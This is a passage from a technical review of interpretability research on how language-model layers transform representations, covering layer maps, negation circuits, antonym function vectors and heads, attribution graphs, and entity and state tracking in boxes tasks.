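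The same table creates a problem for Yoo's interpretation. In the high group, where the linear map leaves the most unexplained, the size of r is almost uncorrelated with how much the output changes (0.06). The overall correlation of 0.82 is higher than the correlation within any group, so it partly reflects differences between groups.

An average error of 0.41 is also hard to reconcile with near-perfect alignment, if both describe the same tokens. If the full update has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with T(h) − h, and r is at right angles to T(h) − h, then r is only 14% as long as the update. For r to be 41% as long as the next-layer vector, the update would have to be nearly three times as long as that vector. The updates in Razzhigaev and colleagues' models were far smaller than that.

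Geometric measures of change can be poor guides to which layers a model can do without. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) compares three kinds of measure across 31 models: how the overall subspace moves between layers, how many nearest neighbours a text keeps, and how well a layer agrees with the last layer. Only the third kind did better than random choice at selecting which 15% or 20% of layers to delete.

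### Predicting the effect of a push

A more demanding test of a layer map is to predict what an intervention will do before carrying it out. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, did this for three sizes of GPT-2, with concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. For a given prompt, they followed the last token's vector, estimated each layer's Jacobian, and compressed each Jacobian to a 32 × 32 matrix, keeping the mean difference vector for the concept as one of the 32 directions. The product of the matrices from layer k onwards predicts how far a small push along the concept's direction at layer k will move the concept's final score.

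On held-out prompts, the average rank correlation between these predictions and the results of real pushes at every layer was 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. The predictions were also useful for steering. Pushing equally hard at every layer generally took two to five times as much energy (the sum of the squared pushes) as dividing the push according to the matrices.

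Calculus guarantees some of this success, because the chain rule means that multiplying the full Jacobians gives the exact effect of a very small push in any smooth network, however nonlinear. The result shows that 32 of GPT-2-large's 1,280 dimensions are enough to carry the effect of these pushes to the output, but it doesn't show that the model is linear. The matrices also depend on the prompt, so they can't be reused like the operators for capitals or plurals. Results from three sizes of one old model are weak evidence that the fit improves with scale in general.

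Still, this approach avoids the main weakness of Yoo's. Nettasinghe and Joseph predict how the output responds to a change they choose, so a large error doesn't matter if it is in a direction that doesn't affect the concept.

### Can a transformation have a meaning?

These methods describe transformations numerically. In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) propose a way to also assign them meanings. In their system, a vector refers to an object, and each number in it is the value of one of the object's properties. A matrix instead links properties of the input to properties they imply, and each entry is the strength of one such implication.

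Suppose a vector has 0.9 for "has feathers" and 0.8 for "lays eggs". One column of a matrix contains 0.5 and 0.25, and we interpret both entries as implying "is a bird". The output, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.65, is then the value of "is a bird". If the two entries implied different properties, the output would represent a new property that combines them. Giunti and Garavaglia call the pair of maps, one for values and one for properties, a transforming concept. Some transforming concepts change the properties, while others change only the values.

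In a companion paper, *The Transformer Paradigm*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) stress that some transformations don't exist until the model reads a prompt. An attention head uses trained matrices to compute new matrices from the current text, and the new matrices determine how the head transforms each token. As an illustration, they cite a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 72.8% of conversations when a 187-word prompt gave it a personality, and in 35.5% when a 21-word prompt only told it to pass as human. They don't present this as a test of their view, and it wouldn't be a good one, since any theory in which the output depends on the prompt allows for such a difference.

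It's difficult to see what could refute the semantics as it stands, because once we choose properties for the input and the matrix, the properties of the output follow by definition. Giunti and Garavaglia deliberately leave open what would make one choice right and another wrong. Their use of individual coordinates adds to the problem, because those coordinates aren't special in a transformer's residual stream. The semantics also gives no basis for choosing between the two toy operations for negation, since subtracting (0, 2) and multiplying by −1 can both count as keeping every property and changing only the values.

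Researchers could test an account of how a layer changes a representation by fixing the properties in advance, for example as directions found with probes and confirmed with interventions. They could then use the layer's matrices to predict which properties should appear in its output, and check this on new text. Another test could use the rule that functions without trained parameters must preserve the meaning of every number. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is one such function, so a property readable from one number before ReLU should still be readable from the same number afterwards. This prediction would fail if the model distinguishes cases by how negative the number is.

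*The Transformer Paradigm* suggests studying which changes to the input create or suppress transformations that depend on the prompt. Patching would test a transformation's proposed meaning more directly. One could copy the matrices a head computed for one prompt into a run on another, and check whether the head then transforms the second prompt's tokens as that meaning predicts.

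## How do models compute negation and opposites?

A mean difference vector or a rotation describes where negated sentences lie relative to plain ones. To learn how a model gets from "not an amphibian" to an answer such as "dog", researchers have to trace the attention heads and MLPs that produce the answer. Zhou and colleagues traced them for prompts of the form "X that is not Y is".

### Half right, but sensitive to "not"

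Each of the 648 negated prompts has a positive partner with "indeed" in place of "not". Each pair has two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and a model is right if it gives the correct one the higher score. Llama-3.1-8B got 95.2% of the positive prompts right but only 50.5% of the negated ones, which is about chance. A typical mistake was to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

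Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how often "not" shifts the scores in the right direction. Suppose the score of "dog" minus the score of "frog" is −4 with "indeed" and −1 with "not". The model still prefers "frog", so its answer is wrong, but "not" has moved the difference by 3 towards "dog". In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference moved the right way in 97.4% of pairs. The other five models, all of roughly the same size, gave similar results:

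| Model | Positive prompts right (%) | Negated prompts right (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Negated prompts right, late attention disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

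Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts even the smallest shift, and part of the shift could come from "indeed" making "frog" more likely. Still, a model that ignored "not" and guessed would be unlikely to be so consistent. Snapshots of OLMo-2 from its training are also evidence against guessing, because its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered. This suggests that the model learned a bias towards the positive answer.

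### What a probe would find

Next, they looked at the vector at the last token of Y ("amphibian" in the example). They reduced the vectors at each layer to their two dimensions of greatest variance, and fitted a linear classifier to separate "amphibian" after "not" from "amphibian" after "indeed". By layer 4 of 32, a single direction separated held-out examples almost perfectly, so attention must have moved information about "not" to that token by then.

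Zhou and colleagues think it plausible that the vector here is the vector for Y plus a vector n for "not". If so, a probe would detect n, and a mean difference vector would reproduce it. Both would describe this position accurately but wouldn't explain the answer. If we decoded the vector directly, adding n would change the score of a word with output vector γ by n·γ, whatever Y is, so it would raise the score of "solid" just as much after "not in Asia" as after "not a gas". To get different answers, later layers have to combine "not" with the particular Y.

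### From "not" to the answer

To find those layers, Zhou and colleagues intervened in two ways at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The first was path patching, which limits the routes by which a change can reach the output. They copied the attention outputs of a few neighbouring layers, such as 12 to 14, from the positive run into the negated run. They kept the attention weights in all other layers as they were, so later heads couldn't respond by attending to different positions, but they recomputed the MLPs. They then counted how often the preferred answer flipped from "dog" to "frog".

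The patch both removes information about "not" and adds information from the positive prompt, so either could explain a flip. The second method, attention ablation, only removes information. It restricts a head to the current token and the first token, a meaningless start marker, so the head can't bring in anything from the rest of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's last token already gives 79.5% of its attention to these two positions on average, so the restriction should disturb the model less than setting the heads' outputs to zero.

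Both methods pointed to attention around layer 14. Disabling it sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling attention around layer 17 improved accuracy. Disabling much later layers made little difference. These tests used the average scores of several right and several wrong answers per prompt, so the results don't depend on one particular word.

### Building "not Y" and suppressing Y

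Attention could contribute around layer 14 in two ways. It could suppress words related to Y, making the other possible answers more likely, or it could supply a new vector for "not Y" that promotes suitable answers. To tell these apart, Zhou and colleagues decoded the attention outputs into words with the logit lens. The outputs promoted "solid" when Y was "gas", "America" for places in Asia, and "inland" for places near the ocean.

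Zhou and colleagues used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check the ten most promoted words at each layer from 10 to 18. It found words related to "not Y" in at least one layer for more than 80% of prompts. The same check on the most suppressed words found words related to Y for more than 30% of prompts. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the model both suppresses Y and constructs "not Y", and that constructing "not Y" matters more.

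The comparison between 80% and 30% probably exaggerates the difference. Far more words fit "not in Europe" than "in Europe", and the checker has up to 90 promoted words per prompt to search for a match. The checker's instructions also include an example that accepts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". A useful control would be to give the checker the same words with a Y from a different prompt and see how often it still finds a match. But suppression alone wouldn't explain why "solid" comes up for gases and "inland" for the coast.

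The last step is from "not Y" to a specific answer. To find the MLPs involved, Zhou and colleagues computed how much each one raises the score of the right answer over the wrong one:

contribution = (MLP's output) · (γ(right answer) − γ(wrong answer))

They subtracted each MLP's contribution in the positive run from its contribution in the negated run, and also compared the negated run with and without attention ablation. The MLPs that scored highest in both comparisons were mostly in layers 17 to 25. They used sparse autoencoders to split these MLPs' outputs into features. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". On a prompt about things that are not gases at room temperature, another promoted "metal" and "silver". These examples are encouraging, but they come from a manual search through about 50 features for each of 20 prompts,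 which found 13 interpretable features across 8 prompts.

### Why the model still says "frog"

The model often answers "frog" even though layer 14 supplies a vector for "not amphibian". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention heads in later layers that promote words associated with the negated term regardless of "not". They disabled attention in every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. Starting at layer 17 raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% without retraining. Accuracy on positive prompts was close to its usual level with the same layers disabled, so it didn't depend much on those heads.

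Decoding an earlier vector with the logit lens, which skips the later layers, helped much less than disabling attention. It reached 53.6% at the best layer. This fits the rest of the account, because skipping layers also removes the MLPs that turn "not Y" into an answer, but disabling attention does not.

The 67.8% is slightly inflated because it is the best result from trying every starting layer on the same prompts. The model still got almost a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention isn't the only cause of its mistakes.

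The model uses the information that "not" is present, but another process pushes the answer the other way. A study that used only a probe and the model's answers would miss this competition. The probe would decode "not" almost perfectly at layer 4, while the answers would look like guesses because they reflect only the net result of the two processes. Researchers would probably conclude that the model represents "not" but doesn't use it.

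Something similar may happen when a model rewrites a text to have the opposite sentiment. In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert identify one mechanism that keeps the original sentiment, mainly in certain attention heads, and another that combines the target sentiment with the text's emotional words. Modifying key heads made the model flip the sentiment more often.

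### The same search in GPT-2

Interventions can identify important components without showing what those components do. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) patched attention outputs from plain sentences into negated ones in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. The heads with the largest effects were mostly in layers 4 to 6, roughly the same relative depth as layer 14 of 32. Disabling randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

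Their measure was the log probability of a target word after the plain sentence minus its log probability after the negated one:

score = log P(target | plain) − log P(target | negated)

They count a negative score as a success, which makes sense only if the target fits the negated sentence. If the target is "Paris" and the sentence begins "The capital of France is not", a model that handles negation should make "Paris" less likely, which would make its score positive.

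When the researchers set the chosen heads' outputs to zero, the score rose on their own test sentences but fell slightly on an outside benchmark. They attribute the reversal to differences between artificial templates and natural text. The heads clearly affect how the model responds to negated sentences, but this isn't good evidence that they compute negation, because removing them can move the score either way and the sign of the score is hard to interpret.

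Both studies deal with explicit markers such as "not" and "cannot". Zhou and colleagues leave out words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". Their circuit may not apply when an event in a text cancels an earlier fact, for example when someone takes a jar out of a box.

### A vector that asks for opposites

Producing the opposite of a word is simpler than completing "not Y", because the word itself largely determines the answer. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a vector that makes a model produce opposites. They prompted GPT-J with several word pairs, such as hot and cold, followed by a new word, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token across these prompts. They then gave it prompts with shuffled answers, so the pairs no longer showed the task. While the model processed these, they replaced one head's output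 at a time with its average from the unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

They selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to a prompt containing only a new word, GPT-J produced the right opposite for 48.2% of the words it had got right when given ten example pairs. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', where it raised the share of completions containing the opposite from 0.3% to 67.7%.

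The antonym function vector must trigger an operation in later layers that depends on the word, because a fixed offset like the one in king − man + woman couldn't produce opposites in both directions. If the same offset led from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" to "hot", adding it twice would lead back to "hot", which only a zero vector can do. The reliance on later layers also explains why function vectors have almost no effect when added near the end of the network, where too few layers remain to carry out the operation.

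Decoding the antonym vector directly gives words like "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which are about reversal but aren't answers. Todd and colleagues built another vector that matched its 100 most likely words, but it produced the right opposite only 4.8% of the time. Matching the probabilities of the whole vocabulary raised this to 39.6%. Much of what makes the vector work is therefore not visible in its top words.

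They also tried combining tasks by arithmetic. To get a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, they computed

copy the last item + capital of the first item − copy the first item

The result was right 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a function vector taken directly from examples of the combined task. When the same method was used for the opposite of the last word, it was right only 7% of the time, although GPT-J was right 25% of the time when given ten examples. Function vectors can therefore pass this composition test for some operations, but not for opposites.

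A function vector doesn't identify the components that carry out the operation, and it can be built from different sets of heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads whose output on a task differs most from their average output on ordinary text. For one task, this method shared only two of its ten heads with Todd and colleagues' method, but its vector scored higher (0.37 against 0.27).

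### Attention heads that reverse a word

Some attention heads may compute negation or opposites themselves. A head computes an attention weight for each position, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the vector at the current position. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head is a linear operator. Researchers can read its matrix from the model's parameters instead of fitting one to pairs of vectors.

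The blog post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* looks for operators of this kind with 54 pairs of opposites. It takes each word's vector after the first layer, multiplies it by a head's matrix and decodes the result. For the best head in Pythia-1B, the top word among the 108 words in the pairs was the listed opposite a little over 60% of the time. Some of the misses were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud". The post tests 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, and 11 of them appeared to have such heads.

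An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The largest eigenvalues of the antonym heads' matrices are close to −1, so these matrices reverse vectors along some directions and barely change their length. The flip from (x, y) to (x, −y) in the two-number example is a simple case. The post suggests that antonym heads work like this, reversing some directions and copying the category along others, so that the opposite of "north" is still a compass direction.

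Manipulating the reversed directions to confirm this gave inconclusive results. A matrix also shows only what a head would do with a word, not whether the head attends to that word in a real prompt. To check this, the post replaces each head's output with its average on a list of opposites. In two of the four models tested, replacing the head that looked best from its matrix did the most damage. In the other two, replacing a different head did more.

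### "The opposite of small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (released in October 2024), names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. They first train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. They substitute it for the MLPs and, for the prompt under study, fix all the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. They also add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from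 the original's. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and error terms, plus the prompt's tokens:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The graph's nodes are the features, and its links are the contributions. An automatic procedure removes nodes and links with little influence on the output, and researchers group the remaining features by hand according to the texts that activate them.

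In all three languages, the graph for "small" had features for the idea of an opposite, the idea of smallness and the language of the prompt. These led to features for "large" and then to the right word. Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group of features in the original model and activating another group in its place:

| Part of the task | Features swapped | Where | New output |
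|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "antonym" for "synonym" | middle layers, last token | a synonym of "small" |
| Operand | "small" for "hot" | early layers, at the word "small" | the opposite of "hot" |
| Language | one language for another | first few layers, last token | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts, yet the model answered in the language of the prompt being changed. This is good evidence that the model represents the operation separately from both the word it applies to and the language of the answer. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also changed the output language of multilingual models, but using a few features in the final layers.

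The separation isn't complete. Of the 27 features in the groups shared across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified graphs. English also seems to be the default, because the features for "large" have stronger direct effects on English words. To change the operation, Lindsey and colleagues activated the synonym features at six times their natural strength, although about four times was enough to switch the answer in each language.

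They compare the antonym and synonym features to function vectors. The dot products between the vectors that the antonym features read and those that the synonym features read are all positive, so two operations can have opposite effects without having opposite vectors.

### How "small" becomes "large"

The graph showed "small" features contributing to "large" features, which is the most important step, but it didn't show how the antonym features affected that step. They seemed to change which positions the attention heads attended to, and the graph couldn't capture this because its attention weights were fixed.

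Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to fill this gap. Before normalisation, the score that determines how much attention position q gives to position k is

score = h_qᵀ M h_k

where M is a matrix specific to the head. If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. Suppose an "opposite" feature has strength 2 at the last token, an "adjective" feature has strength 3 at "petit", and M gives this pair a weight of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

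For the French prompt, a limited number of heads carried out the step from "small" to "large". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features where these heads compute their attention from the last token, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself and related words such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features at the adjective's position had a similar but smaller effect. So the "opposite" features direct the heads to the adjective, and the transformation happens as the heads bring the adjective's content to the last token. This fits the blog post's account of antonym heads, though Kamath and colleagues didn't test whether the heads' matrices have the same eigenvalues.

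### How much do the graphs explain?

An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so its links are hypotheses about the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model without fixing the attention weights or adding error terms. On prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, the substitute gave the same next token 50% of the time. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms, and two networks can produce the same output in different ways.

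Interventions on the original model are a better test. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically, and this agreement is not informative. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. The swaps for "the opposite of small" provide such evidence, but they use artificially strong activations, which makes it less clear how the model works under normal conditions.

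The examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as typical behaviour. Simplifying the graphs with the default settings removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graphs explain.

Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, covers hundreds of prompts and several models, but its interventions act on the attention of whole layers, so they don't identify which heads build "not Y". Fixing the attention weights in other layers can also make a component look more important than it is when the model runs normally. In a task where the model repeats a name from earlier in the text, Kamath and colleagues found that later heads partly compensate when other heads stop attending to the name. When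 the researchers fixed the other heads' attention, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

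## Do models update a described situation step by step?

When a model reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it may update a running record of what is in each box, or it may work out the contents from the earlier text only when it reaches a question about them. Only the first case involves an update that an operator for "remove" could describe.

The puzzle with seven boxes can have up to 12 instructions, but some questions don't require tracking. If no instruction affects the box in question, copying its initial contents gives the right answer, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy separately for each number of instructions that affect the box.

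### Looking for a running record

Tang and colleagues turned the two possibilities into predictions about probes. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and used prompts that end with "Box 1 contains the". For each of the 100 possible objects, they trained a global and a local linear probe on the vector at the final "the". The global probe predicted which of the seven boxes the object was in, or that it was in none, while the local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box named at the end of the prompt.

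If the model kept a running record in this vector, the global probes should have been accurate. On objects that the text mentioned, their accuracy stayed below 30% at every layer, compared with about 12% for guessing, while the local probes reached nearly 90%. Another set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned. So the vector carries some information about the other boxes' objects, but a linear probe can't recover which box they are in.

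If each box holds one object, a probe that always answers "no" is right about six objects in seven, or 86%, so 90% accuracy is only a small improvement. The share of objects in the box that the probes found is better evidence. At the final "the", the local probes found 63% of these objects. Similar probes on the box numbers inside the instructions found only 29%, although their accuracy was almost the same (88%). The model therefore seems to assemble the contents of Box 1 only after Box 1 appears in the question.

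The model could still go through the instructions in order at that point, one layer after another. If it did, and two instructions affected Box 1, probes for the box's original contents should do best in early layers, probes for its contents after the first instruction somewhat later, and probes for its final contents later still. Tang and colleagues found no such order and conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel.

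CodeLlama-13B is weak at this task. With these prompts, it listed exactly the right objects for only 2–29% of non-empty boxes, depending on how many instructions affected the box. For the test across layers, the researchers used only examples the model answered correctly. Both tests gave similar results on the stronger Llama-3.1-70B.

Each account of how the model works predicted a different pattern of success across probes and layers, so these probes tested a hypothesis about the model's process. The failures were as informative as the successes, but they rule out only a record that linear probes can read from the vectors tested.

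A more powerful probe may not show whether a model tracks a situation, because the probe can do the tracking itself. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) used stories in which people pick up objects and walk between rooms. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B got an object's location right 42% of the time. A decoder that links its predictions from sentence to sentence reached 98.1%. It predicts where each person is and who holds each object, then applies a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is and any other object stays where it was. But the same decoder reached 98.5% when Liu gave it only the input embeddings of each sentence, which contain no information from earlier sentences. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether Qwen tracks the objects.

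### Removing the jar from every box

Tang and colleagues found that models process "Put the watch into Box 1" with much the same mechanism they use for the initial description. Attention heads in the middle layers find where the object for Box 1 appears in the text. Heads in later layers attend to that position and raise the score of the word there.

Removal can't work by copying, since the right answer leaves a word out. The researchers compared the scores of objects with and without a "Remove" instruction. The instruction raised the scores of most objects, perhaps because it made clear that the answer should be an object, but it raised the removed object's score less. This relative suppression also appeared, more weakly, when the instruction and the question concerned different boxes.

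To find its source, they trained a probe for each pair of object and box to classify the object as absent, present or removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could read "removed" at both "jar" and "2". They then erased the directions these probes read, as in concept removal. Erasing them at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again. Erasing them at "2" did not, even though probes were more accurate there.

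So the model uses a suppression tag on the object, regardless of the box. This is partly because the model processes "jar" before it reads which box the instruction names, so the vector at "jar" can mark the jar for removal but can't reflect the words "from Box 2". The problem doesn't show up on the benchmark because no object is ever in two boxes, so removing the jar from everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from Box 2.

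Tang and colleagues used this to predict three kinds of failure and wrote 300 prompts for each. In the table, a failure means the model wrongly left the object out. The repair figures show how often erasing the tag at the single layer that worked best brought the object back in those cases.

| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B (%) | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B (%) | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B (%) | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
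|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

The two-pill case is the best evidence. In the hat case, a reader might reasonably assume that the instruction names the wrong box and that someone did remove the hat. The 70-billion-parameter model almost never failed in the peach case, so its repair rate of 50% was measured on only a few prompts. In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag helped less in the peach case, probably because the model also has to recognise that "put" came after "remove".

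The explanation of the removal circuit is still incomplete, even with the tag identified. The researchers tried to show that the removal instruction passes on the removed object's position, as "put" does, but patching the whole instruction changed the answer as predicted only about 15% of the time.

### A swap that waits for the question

Swapping two boxes gives similar results in other models. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026), Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock. The text then swaps R and S and asks about R. Earlier work suggests that models mark each box and its object with a shared label, called a binding ID. Say R and the rabbit have ID 0, and S and the sock have ID 1. The model could rewrite both boxes' contents at the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and look for ID 1 instead of ID 0 when asked about R.

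Oh and Demberg found evidence that two Gemma and two Llama models redirect the search. Patching showed that information about the sock goes directly from the sentence that introduced it to the answer, without passing through an updated representation of Box R. Patching the vector at the end of the question changed the answer more than patching the one at the end of the swap instruction.

They then changed the ID used for lookup in Gemma-2-9B by adding the mean difference vector between two IDs to the vectors that a group of attention heads uses to search the text. The ratio of attention on the new ID's positions to attention on the old ID's positions rose about 14-fold. When they also shifted the IDs stored at the original positions, this effect almost disappeared, as we'd expect if the heads match the lookup ID against the stored IDs. In the Llama models, shifting the search vectors had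 little effect and shifting the stored IDs had more. Adding a fixed vector can therefore carry out part of an update in Gemma-2-9B, but it changes the ID used for lookup rather than a description of the boxes.

The instruction itself can still store information about the objects. At each layer, a transformer keeps two vectors for every token: a key, which determines how much attention later tokens give it, and a value, which they copy when they attend to it. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) hid the descriptions of the boxes from the question's tokens and left only "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B" visible. Three models named the right object at most 6% of the time. They then trained a small add-on that changed only how the question's tokens read the stored keys and values, and accuracy rose to 75–100%. Since the instruction names no objects, its keys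 and values must already have held information about them.

Wu and Shomali used code to test how the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B uses the stored information. The prompt sets b = 18 and c = 20, then a = b + 1. They replaced the keys and values of the last line with those from a run where it was a = c + 1. The model then answered 21 in 64% of cases, but never when the line c = 20 was hidden. So it uses the last line mainly to find out which other line to read. With every line but the last hidden, the trained versions could also recover the value of b, from the token "b" in layers 12 to 15. They added 1 only when asked about a. Even this hidden record therefore seems to contain the operation's input rather than its result, though the add-on may do some of the computing itself.

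### The new value is there, but the old one wins

If a model leaves old facts in place and searches for the right one at the end, it can pick an outdated fact. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) changed a value several times in a dialogue and then asked for the current one. For example, a user first prefers to learn visually and later prefers reading. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old value, a linear probe on its last layer still assigned the current value an average probability of 85%. With shuffled labels, the figure was at most about 6%.

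The current value was still decodable when the model answered incorrectly. However, old values' share of the attention to old and current values was 19 percentage points higher on average in the wrong answers. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, removing heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of such errors, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 9%.

Larger models also have trouble with long histories. Guo and colleagues gave two commercial models logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its attempts ran out of space. Both got all 40 right when the prompt stated the final state. These models write out reasoning before they answer, so their mistakes don't show which internal mechanism failed.

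### Networks that do combine several steps

Transformers can learn to combine many changes internally. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), models learned to work out the order of three or five objects after up to 100 rearrangements. A step-by-step method would need another layer for every rearrangement. It's faster to combine neighbouring rearrangements first, because

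a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

After one layer, a vector can represent the combined effect of two rearrangements, and each further layer can double that number. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since 2⁷ is 128.

Li and colleagues predicted what probing and patching should find for each of several methods a model might use. The length of sequence whose final order a probe can read should grow by a fixed amount per layer if the model works step by step, and double with each layer if it combines operations in pairs. The trained models followed the doubling pattern, and some also computed early on whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. This doesn't prove that they combine operations in pairs, because other methods could produce the same patterns. If they do, their middle layers represent operations instead of situations, and the network itself composes those operations.

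Tang and colleagues suggest that ordinary models don't update the contents of boxes step by step because the text names every object. The model can retrieve the word "watch" from earlier in the text, whereas a list of rearrangements never states the final order.

Ordinary models can also pass information along a chain, but not very far. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, used programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and asked for D. Thirteen models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. The researchers then added one trained linear map to a middle layer of Qwen3-8B and left the model's own weights unchanged:

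h → sh + BAh

Here s is a number close to 1 and BA is a matrix of rank 8. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%. The added map works on each token separately, so the model's existing attention heads must carry the information from line to line. Probes showed this information moving further along the chain from layer 16 to layer 22. But no variable in these programs changes its value, so the result applies to following references, not to replacing old facts with new ones.

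### One map for each action

Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, looked directly for operators that describe actions. Yang gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, prompts describing containers that were empty or held something red, blue, green or yellow. Each action either emptied a container or filled it with one of the colours. For each action, Yang fitted an affine map Wh + b from h, the end-of-prompt vector before the action, to the corresponding vector after it, then tested the map on containers not used in the fitting.

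The test compares the map's output with the whole vector that the model itself computes after the action:

error = ‖(Wh + b) − h′‖ / ‖h′ − h‖

Leaving h unchanged gives an error of 1. If an action moves the vector from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and the map predicts (4, 2), the error is 2/4, or 0.5.

At layer 28, a linear probe identified the container's state 83% of the time, compared with 21% when Yang randomised the labels. Replacing the vector there with one for another state shifted the model's answer towards that state more than a control replacement did, so the answer depends on the state encoded at that layer. The action maps had an average error of 0.52, much lower than the 0.92 from adding a mean difference vector, but still about half the distance that the vector moved. A more flexible, non-linear method did no better.

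Next came pairs of actions, such as filling a container with red and then with blue:

| Prediction of the vector after two actions | Average error |
|---|---|
| Leave the vector unchanged | 1.00 |
| Apply the first action's map, then the second's | 0.81 |
| Apply only the second action's map | 0.69 |
| Apply one map fitted to both actions together | 0.44 |

The map fitted to both actions shows that an affine map can predict the final vector fairly well. Chaining two separate maps doesn't, and it is even worse than ignoring the first action. Filling a container with blue makes it blue whatever it held before, so a good map for "blue" should discard what "red" did. The predictions with and without the first action differ by

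W_blue (A_red(h) − h)

where A_red is the whole map for "red" and W_blue is the matrix for "blue". If W_blue discarded the change made by the first map, this difference would be zero and both predictions would have the same error. Instead, enough of the change survives to move the prediction further from the target.

For all ten pairs of actions, applying the maps in the right order gave a smaller error than applying them in the wrong order. This weaker test would have suggested success on its own, even though the average advantage was only 0.09 and most of it came from pairs in which one action empties the container.

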